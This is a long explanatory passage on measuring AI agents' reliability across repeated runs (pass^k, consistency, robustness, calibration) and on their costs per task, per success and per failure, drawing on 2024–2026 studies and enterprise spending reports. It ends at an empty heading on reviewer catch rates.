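Two agents can both succeed on 60% of tasks when they try each one once. The steady one always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. The erratic one has a 60% chance on every task, so its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is 0.6^8, or 1.7%.

| | One try | All of eight tries (pass^8) | At least one of eight (pass@8) |
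| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

The steady agent is much easier to use, because once the shop knows which four kinds of request it fails on, employees can handle those. The erratic agent can fail on any request, so someone has to check all of them.

If runs are independent and an agent's average success rate is p, the share of tasks it completes in all k runs (pass^k) must lie between p^k and p. It equals p^k if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and p if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. In the original τ-bench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. The possible range was 1.9% to 61%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. That result is from 2024 and is weak evidence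 of how reliable agents are now.

There is a more recent pair of models that comes close to the imaginary one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. The researchers, from Microsoft and several universities, graded each run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had almost the same success rate:

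| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on one try | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 (45.6%) | 68 (13.4%) |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 129 (25.4%) | 408 (80.5%) |
| Tasks never passed | 147 (29.0%) | 31 (6.1%) |

These models have similar success rates, so a company that looked only at that measure would miss how much they differ in consistency. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3, which succeeded at least once on nearly every task.

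The paper's own pass^20 figures are higher, at 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because Li and colleagues raised each task's success rate to the 20th power. They chose this shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But their figure for the leader, Claude Opus 5, seems to come from the unbiased formula, since it is 47.5%, exactly the share of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs. With the same formula for both models, Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about two points rather than 0.6.

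Even rare failures unrelated to the agent can also break a long streak. Li and colleagues counted technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If 1% of runs hit such an error, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. The simulated customer, played by a small model, can also spoil a run by inventing facts. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages for this, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. A team that finds a low pass^k should read some of the failed trajectories before it blames the agent.

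Coding agents show a similar trade-off. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), each model had five attempts at each programming task. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. The paper reasonably suggests Opus 5.5 for users who can check several attempts. It suggests GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right, which is less convincing because Opus 5.5 also earned full credit on more of its individual attempts (26.6% against 23.4%). GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for those users only if they can tell in advance which tasks it handles dependably.

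### Measuring consistency

pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how steady it is. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure steadiness separately. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. One was GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other was τ-bench Airline, where they kept only the 26 tasks that Amazon's audit had not flagged as flawed. They defined twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (how often an agent breaks rules, and how badly).

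For outcome consistency, they take the share of a task's runs that succeeded, written p̂, and compute:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It is also 1 if all five runs fail, because it measures only whether the runs have the same outcome, so it means little without the success rate. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, succeeded on only 20.5% of the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

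The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but it would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.05 with 20, because random successes and failures often split unevenly, and five runs always do. A company that tests one configuration five times and another 20 times therefore can't compare their scores directly. The formula in the first draft of the paper was also wrong, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page. It gave zero to any task where the five runs did not all have the same outcome, so consistency figures from that draft are too low.

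Two further measures compare how often the agent uses each type of action and the order of its actions between runs. Suppose the refund agent normally calls `verify_identity`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`, but in one run it fetches the policy before it checks the customer's identity. The mix of actions is the same, so the first measure is 1. Matching the usual order takes two edits to a four-step sequence, so the second measure is 0.5.

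Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. The measure of order doesn't distinguish harmless changes, such as fetching the refund policy early, from serious ones, such as paying a refund before checking identity. A final consistency measure is how much an agent's use of resources, such as time and money, varies between runs.

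### Measuring robustness

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the refund agent succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 72% when something changes, its robustness to that change is 0.9.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents responded to three kinds of change, one at a time. For faults, they made tools fail with 20% probability, for example by timing out or returning a login error. For formats, they altered details such as tool names and the layout of the data the tools returned. For wording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. An agent should produce the same result whether it is told "Cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

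Most models handled the faults and format changes well. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and its effect varied more between models. On Princeton's tracker, the 15 models' scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, averaged over the two benchmarks. This is surprising because a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a different phrase. One possible reason is that a failed tool returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas nothing warns an agent that it has misread a request.

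The lesson for the shop is to word each test case in several ways. Repeating identical text measures only the randomness in the agent and the simulated customer, but real customers rarely word a request the same way twice.

Dividing by the normal success rate can favor weak agents, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little room to get worse. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5.5.

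### Measuring predictability

An agent that fails 10% of the time is more useful if it can identify which tasks it failed. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. They checked these confidence reports in two ways.

Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The evaluator groups runs by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Suppose the refund agent is 90% confident on 60 runs and succeeds on 48 of them, which is 80%. It is 60% confident on the other 40 and succeeds on 24, which is 60%. The average gap is 0.6 × 10 points + 0.4 × 0 points, or 6 points, so the calibration score is 0.94.

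Discrimination measures whether the agent's confidence scores are higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The evaluator pairs every successful run with every failed one and finds the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher score. Random scores would give about 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to identify which cases are wrong. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

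### How much reliability has improved

The 15 models came out over about 24 months. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy, their term for the success rate, rose much faster than reliability over that time. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. They suggest that agents can fail in more ways on GAIA's open-ended tasks. Calibration improved noticeably on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

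Two OpenAI models show what this looks like on the airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
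| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the success rate, so small differences mean little. The gains in success rate and calibration are large enough to take seriously, but results on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and only 0.61 on GAIA.

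The finding that reliability has barely improved can mislead, because outcome consistency by design ignores whether the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent always fails the same 40% of tasks and always completes the rest, and a new version always fails only 20%. Customers would call the new version more reliable, and its pass^8 rises from 60% to 80%, but its outcome consistency stays at 1. This may also help explain why small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues think large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but small models also fail more tasks every time, which raises their consistency score.

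The overall reliability score is even harder to interpret because it averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.70 on the airline tasks despite failing four out of five of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the tests begin. This seems better for a company, because a high score on one measure then can't make up for a failure on another.

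The results probably overstate how consistent the agents would be in companies. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, to zero where a model allowed it. Companies often use a higher setting, so their agents may vary more. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different harness could change the results.

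### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and Princeton's tracker listed no newer models in late November 2026. Several stronger models have come out since. One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models get better, because an agent that succeeds on every task is also perfectly consistent.

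Rabanser and colleagues respond to this argument in an appendix. They accept that it is correct for a perfect agent, but consider it "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making harder benchmarks. Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. If one always fails the same tasks, a company can find and fix the problem or keep those tasks away from the agent. A success rate measured under normal conditions also doesn't show whether an agent breaks down when a request changes slightly.

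Some newer results support the objection. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the remaining six. These results are very close to those of the steady agent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the cause of faults in computer systems. Agents using Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases in only one or two of three attempts. With Sol, that share fell to 7% to 8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points. Most of the stronger model's benefit came from repeating its successes more reliably.

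On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.4 had a higher success rate on a single try than the newer GPT-6 Astra (65.4% to 58.3%), but it passed all 20 runs on only 128 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 231. A company that chose between them by single-try success rate would get the model that is dependable on far fewer tasks.

Even models that almost always succeed can differ in how reliably they do so when the wording changes. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models on simple questions, each in four closely related versions. It then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each version four times. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

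These tests are only indirect evidence about agents, because the models answered in one turn and had no tools. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and most of the errors came from misreading pictures, which matters little for refunds. But they found that a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so a team that tests a single wording could easily miss one that makes its agent fail.

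How much a company learns from repeated runs depends on how good its agent already is. If the agent has a 90% success rate, its pass^8 could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so repeated runs can add a lot of information. At 99%, the range is only 92% to 99%, and they add little. They still matter for longer streaks, because pass^100 could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. The best model in Li and colleagues' evaluation succeeded on 66.5% of single tries, which suggests that repeated runs are still well worth paying for when agents do complicated business tasks.

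Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. They suggest that users drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. The shop has good reason to want the same refund decision every time, but it may not care if the wording of the apology varies.

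*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Like other test results, that share applies only to the configuration tested, so the shop would have to repeat its runs after switching to a stronger model, even if the new model's success rate were higher.

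## What a completed task costs

A company pays for an agent's failed runs as well as its successful ones, so a completed task costs more than a single run.

### The parts of the bill

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Reasoning tokens, which the model writes to work through a problem before it acts, add to the bill even when the provider hides them.

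An agent reads far more than it writes, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the shop's instructions, tool list and the customer's message total 3,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. The five model calls in the kettle refund then read 3,000, 3,500, 4,000, 4,500 and 5,000 tokens, or 20,000 in total. An agent that took ten calls would read 52,500, so doubling the calls multiplies the input by about 2.6.

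With invented amounts, the bill for one refund might look like this:

| Item | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 20,000 at $1 per million | 2.0¢ |
| Visible output tokens | 1,000 at $10 per million | 1.0¢ |
| Reasoning tokens | 2,000 at $10 per million | 2.0¢ |
| Tool and search fees | one lookup at an identity-checking service | 2.0¢ |
| Guardrail checks | two scans by a small model | 0.4¢ |
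| Hosting | a share of the monthly server bill | 0.6¢ |
| Retries | one run in ten crashes before payment and starts again | 0.8¢ |
| Total | | 8.8¢ |

Counting only tokens would leave out more than a third of this bill. Even the full bill omits the time employees spend checking the agent's work.

Many providers cache text that a model has already processed, which means they store it and charge much less when the model reads it again. This changes which part of the bill is largest. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached text was the largest cost at every stage, despite the discount. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output from Kimi K3 made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost.

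Fresh and cached input together made up the other 49% of the cost, which casts doubt on Smékal's argument that shortening the input would save little. The split depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache, so a company should check its own logs before deciding what to cut.

### Why the same task costs more on some runs

Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks and measured a typical spread of 1.34, meaning about two thirds of identical runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this spread implies that the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much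 as the cheapest, which is close to Bai and colleagues' result.

Runs that cost more were often no more accurate. In the study by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. The unsolved problems were presumably harder, which explains some of the gap, but Bai and colleagues suspect that agents also can't detect when they should stop. A company that calculates its costs from successful runs alone will therefore underestimate them.

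Cost also depends on the effort level, a setting on many models that lets the user control how much the model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels on eight models. Several of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to models. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Reasoning tokens accounted for only part of the increase. The agent also made 28.4 model calls per task instead of 14.7, so it read much more input. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna made four times as many calls without reasoning as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

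Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and switching to the highest only if the result fails a check. This matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level, and it was cheaper for most of the proprietary models. But it allows two attempts where the fixed setting allows one, which probably accounts for some of the benefit. It also requires a reliable check and a first attempt that does no harm if it fails, so it suits writing code with automated tests better than issuing refunds.

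The wording of a task also affects its cost. When Smékal shortened a full description to a brief statement of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 30% on average, and by 115% on one of the five tasks. The success rate did not measurably change.

All this makes costs hard to predict. Human estimates of difficulty are a weak guide. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agents were also poor at predicting their own token use. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low.

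A trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal used results from four tasks and a single 11-cent run of a fifth to predict what the fifth task would cost with other descriptions and effort levels. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. To cover 90% of the settings, a company would still have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost.

### Cost per success

Cost per task is total spending divided by the number of tasks attempted. Cost per success divides the same spending by the number of tasks that succeeded. If an agent tries each task once, with an average cost of c and a success rate of p, then:

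$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reports costs for six agents on 300 business tasks. The paper also defines cost-normalised accuracy, which is the success rate divided by the cost per task in dollars, times 100. The cost per success in this table follows from the paper's other figures:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success | Cost-normalised accuracy |
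| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | $6.91 | 14.5 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | $3.97 | 25.2 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | $1.72 | 58.0 |
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | $0.38 | 260.4 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | $2.72 | 36.8 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | $0.45 | 221.6 |

Reflexion repeatedly criticises and revises its own work, while Domain-Tuned is a smaller model trained for the tasks. The figures illustrate the arithmetic, but they are old and not very reliable. Three of the success rates, including Reflexion's, don't match any whole number of successes out of 300, so the paper may have given partial credit or averaged across types of work. Mehta also states that the most accurate agents cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones with comparable performance, but in the table Reflexion costs 4.1 times as much as Plan-Execute and 19 times as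 much as Domain-Tuned. The 4.4 to 10.8 range appears elsewhere in the paper as a result from the software company Aisera.

Cost-normalised accuracy is 100 divided by the cost per success, which is the number of successes that $100 buys. It always ranks agents in the same order as cost per success and gives no information beyond that figure.

An agent that fails often can still score well on both measures if it is cheap to run. For example, an agent that is right only 35% of the time but costs $0.10 per task would have a cost per success of $0.29 and a cost-normalised accuracy of 350, better than all six agents in the table. The shop would have to deal with 65 failures in every 100 requests, and neither measure includes any cost for those failures beyond the tokens they used.

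Cost per success also doesn't show whether a company can get every task done by trying again. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives the measure by assuming that attempts are independent, so an agent with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average, at a cost of c each. The assumption holds for the erratic agent from the previous section, which has a 60% chance of success on every task. At $1 per attempt, it completes any task for an average of $1.67. The steady agent has the same overall cost per success, but it completes six tasks in ten for $1 each and never completes the other four, however much the company spends.

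### Adding the cost of a failure

The solution is to decide what a failure costs and add it to the bill. If each failed task causes a loss of L, then:

$$\text{expected cost per task} = c + (1 - p)L$$

A more expensive agent pays for itself if it prevents enough failures. Setting the expected costs of two agents equal and solving for L gives the break-even loss:

$$L^* = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

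Reflexion costs $5.12 per attempted task and completes 74.1% of tasks, while Domain-Tuned costs $0.27 and completes 70.3%. Over 10,000 tasks, Reflexion costs $48,500 more and completes 380 more tasks, or about $128 for each extra success. If a failure costs the company less than that, Domain-Tuned is the better choice of the two.

The best choice can change when a third agent is available. This table shows the expected cost per task for three of Mehta's agents and the imaginary one that is right 35% of the time:

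| Loss per failure | 35% agent | Domain-Tuned | Plan-Execute | Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $1.24 | $5.12 |
| $10 | $6.60 | $3.24 | $4.05 | $7.71 |
| $80 | $52.10 | $24.03 | $23.72 | $25.84 |
| $200 | $130.10 | $59.67 | $57.44 | $56.92 |

The 35% agent is the cheapest when a failure costs up to $0.48. Domain-Tuned is then the cheapest up to about $61, Plan-Execute from there to $176, and Reflexion above that. At $128, where Reflexion and Domain-Tuned cost the same, Plan-Execute costs about a dollar less than either.

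Small errors in the success rates change the break-even loss a lot. With 300 tasks per agent, the margin of error on the 3.8-point difference between Reflexion and Domain-Tuned is about seven points either way, so Reflexion may not be more accurate. The break-even loss would be $61 if the true difference were eight points and $485 if it were one point.

The company also has to estimate L. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls it the price of error and defines it as the amount a company would pay to avoid one mistake. The paper estimates it for medical diagnosis from data on malpractice lawsuits. It takes the average payout to be $500,000, and its figures imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the price of error is $333. This leaves out harm to the patient, so a hospital should use a much higher figure.

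Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies should typically use the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. In their tests on difficult maths questions, reasoning models were worth the extra money even if a mistake cost well under a dollar. When they also charged $10 for each minute of waiting, reasoning models were worth it only if a mistake cost more than $10. But the tests covered only single answers, and the models differed widely in accuracy. The advice is weaker when a much more expensive agent is only slightly more accurate, as in Mehta's table.

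A single L is also too crude if some kinds of failure cost more than others. Suppose the shop loses $6 when the agent gives up and passes a request to an employee, and $80 when it pays the wrong person. An agent that gives up on 10% of requests costs $0.60 per request in failures. One that pays the wrong person on 5% of requests costs $4.00, although it fails half as often. To account for this, the shop can multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and add up the results.

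### The accuracy-cost frontier

A company that doesn't know L can still rule out some agents. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Four of Mehta's agents are on it: Domain-Tuned, Plan-Execute, ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. The other two are less accurate and more expensive than Domain-Tuned.

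Mehta gives a different list, which includes ReAct-GPT-o3 and leaves out ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. The paper's framework also scores speed, rule-following and reliability, but these measures don't explain why the list includes ReAct-GPT-o3, because Domain-Tuned beats it on them too.

Splitting tasks between two agents can also rule out ReAct-GPT4. If the company sends a random 42% of tasks to Reflexion and the rest to Plan-Execute, the average cost is $2.87, the same as for ReAct-GPT4, but the success rate is 72.8% instead of 72.3%. ReAct-GPT4 is therefore never the cheapest choice, whatever a failure costs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this argument to draw the frontier as straight lines between the best agents.

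That paper first called for researchers to control for cost when they evaluate agents. It reports each agent's average accuracy and total cost from five runs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. According to Mehta, it showed that simple methods could outperform complex agents at a fiftieth of the cost.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied the idea much more widely, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Their software gives each task its own identifier, records the tokens in every model call and multiplies them by a price list that users can update. Prices change quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release), and a company that keeps the token counts can recalculate its costs without running the tests again.

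The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for showing that companies should measure cost than for choosing which model to buy.

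The harness also made a large difference. Agents built for a particular benchmark were usually more accurate than general-purpose ones, but the general-purpose ones cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to test and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an example of the harness's effect, but the agents also used different models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the harness.

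### What companies paid in 2026

Tokens have become much cheaper, but bills have gone up. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an index by the data company Silicon Data in which the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 and that the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Together, these figures imply that the total bill rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Bain attributes the increase to companies moving to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to agents using more tokens per request as they take on harder work.

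Prices may not keep falling for every buyer. eNCA's *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* describes providers raising prices after years of investor subsidies. The price of one type of model can also change quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters, largely because of competition from DeepSeek's R1.

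*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, which sells expense-management software, showing that the firms using AI most heavily spent around $7,500 per employee per month. These firms are extreme cases, and much of the reported spending is on coding tools, so the figures are of little use to the shop in estimating what a refund agent would cost.

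Uber, the best-documented example, encouraged staff to use AI tools as much as possible and spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Uber later lowered its cost per token, partly through better caching and a change of default model. Its chief technology officer did not say whether the company was using more or less computing overall. Cost per token is a poor measure of success because it can fall while agents use more tokens and complete no more work. In May, Uber's president said it was hard to connect AI use with more useful features for customers.

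Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*, describes a survey in which most businesses were paying well above what they expected for AI. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that token costs had led 89% of organisations in a survey by the data software company Cloudera to scale back or redesign their AI plans. A redesign could just mean switching to a cheaper model, so the 89% does not show that nearly all companies are using less AI.

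In a VentureBeat survey, 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). A spending limit on each run would protect companies from the rare run that costs 30 times as much as another. But it would also cause some slow runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, so companies should test the agent with the limit switched on.

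## Whether the agent saves more than it costs

An agent's benefit is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an employee of the kettle shop takes six minutes to handle a refund and costs $30 an hour, or $3.00 per refund. The agent costs 8.8 cents per refund, and an employee spends one minute checking its work, which costs 50 cents. The shop saves about $2.41 per refund, and the check costs almost six times as much as the agent. Most of the inputs to this calculation are the times people take to do the work, which companies often guess.

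### What the work cost before

The baseline is the time, cost and error rate of the work without the agent. Ali and colleagues distinguish baselines estimated by asking staff how long a task takes from those observed by timing people on comparable tasks. They accept estimates for deciding which projects to try first, but not for claiming that a project saved money.

One of their own pilots shows why. The bank that tested credit memos also had a system rewrite ten frequently used internal procedures in a standard form. The owner of each procedure estimated how long the rewrite would take by hand, and how long it would take to bring the system's draft up to a publishable standard. These are the average hours per procedure:

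| System | Procedures | Rewriting by hand | Finishing the system's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 10 | 27.4 | 10.9 |
| Version 2 | 7 | 25.0 | 2.9 |

(The paper gives 10.6 hours for version 1, but its figures for the ten procedures average 10.9.)

The headline result is a fall from 27.4 hours to 2.9, or 89%, but it compares ten procedures with seven. On the same seven procedures, the fall is from 25.0 hours to 2.9, or 88%. Version 2 has no result for the other three, which were among the five procedures that their owners thought would take longest to do manually, at 33 hours each.

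A bigger problem is that nobody timed the work. All ten manual estimates are 17, 25 or 33 hours, which suggests that the owners were choosing from rough bands. Version 2 needed less finishing than version 1 on all seven procedures, and this improvement is more credible because it doesn't depend on the manual estimates. But nobody graded the drafts for accuracy. The procedures covered subjects such as incidents involving vulnerable adults, and a draft that left out a required step might have seemed quick to finish.

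The bank has about 30,000 procedures, so saving 22 hours on each would come to 660,000 hours. The bank saves that much time only if it would otherwise have rewritten every procedure by hand. If it would have left most of them alone, the benefit is whatever clearer procedures are worth to the staff who use them, which could be far less than 22 hours per procedure.

### A formula for annual value

Ali and colleagues also give a formula for the yearly value of a system whose output people review. With some of its terms grouped together, the printed version is:

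$$V = Nw(t_{\text{manual}} - t_{\text{review}}) - Nw\,t_{\text{review}} + B - C - Nh(1 - r)L$$

N is the number of tasks per year, and w is the hourly cost of an employee. The two times are the hours needed to do a task by hand and to review the system's version. B is the value of better quality and of avoiding losses that the old process would have caused. C covers running costs, integration and rework. The last term is the expected loss from errors, where h is the hallucination rate, r is the reviewer catch rate, or the share of errors that human reviewers detect, and L is the average loss from an undetected error.

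This version has two faults. It subtracts review time twice, once inside the brackets and again in the next term. It also multiplies h, which is a rate per sentence, by the number of tasks, as if each memo contained a single sentence. If a task has S factual sentences on average, the corrected formula is:

$$V = Nw(t_{\text{manual}} - t_{\text{review}}) + B - C - NSh(1 - r)L$$

Suppose a bank produces 2,000 memos a year, each with 50 factual sentences. An analyst costs $100 an hour and takes five hours to write a memo by hand, or 1.5 hours to review a draft and half an hour to fix it. The hallucination rate is 1.6%, as in the credit-memo pilot, and reviewers catch 70% of the unsupported sentences. Each one they miss costs the bank $1,000 on average, because most do no harm and a few contribute to a bad loan. With B set to zero for now, the two versions give:

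| Item | As printed | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved after review | +$700,000 | +$700,000 |
| Review time, subtracted again | −$300,000 | – |
| Rework | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Running costs, at $5 per memo | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Integration | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Errors that get past review | −$9,600 | −$480,000 |
| Annual value | +$130,400 | −$40,000 |

Some faults in the printed formula overstate the saving and others understate it, so the result can be roughly right by luck. In this example, the formula shows a gain where there is a loss. The largest correction is to the cost of errors. The drafts contain 1,600 unsupported sentences a year, and reviewers miss 480 of them, whereas the printed formula counts fewer than ten.

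The calculation so far leaves out errors in the analysts' memos. If one in ten of these memos contained a mistake that cost $1,000, those mistakes cost $200,000 a year under the old process. Adding this to B raises the annual value to +$160,000. The bank can't tell whether the system is worthwhile until it has checked some of its old memos for errors, a step that is easy to forget because the evaluation is about the AI.

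The formula also works for agents that take actions rather than write text. For the refund agent, Sh becomes the average number of costly mistakes per request.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes a similar formula, which counts the cost of oversight only once and adds any extra revenue. It argues that oversight and expected losses often outweigh the other terms in financial services, and that companies should measure every term in a pilot because a vendor's demonstration can't provide the values. The paper presents this as a hypothesis.

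Both formulas value a saved hour at what the employee costs. This is reasonable if the bank uses the time to handle more loans or hire fewer analysts, but it overstates the savings if the analysts only end up with a slightly lighter workload. Savings are most visible in the accounts when a company stops paying an outside supplier. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clearest gains came from ending contracts with outside firms, including $2 million to $10 million a year for outsourced customer service and document processing. The companies supplied these figures themselves.

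### How many errors reviewers catch

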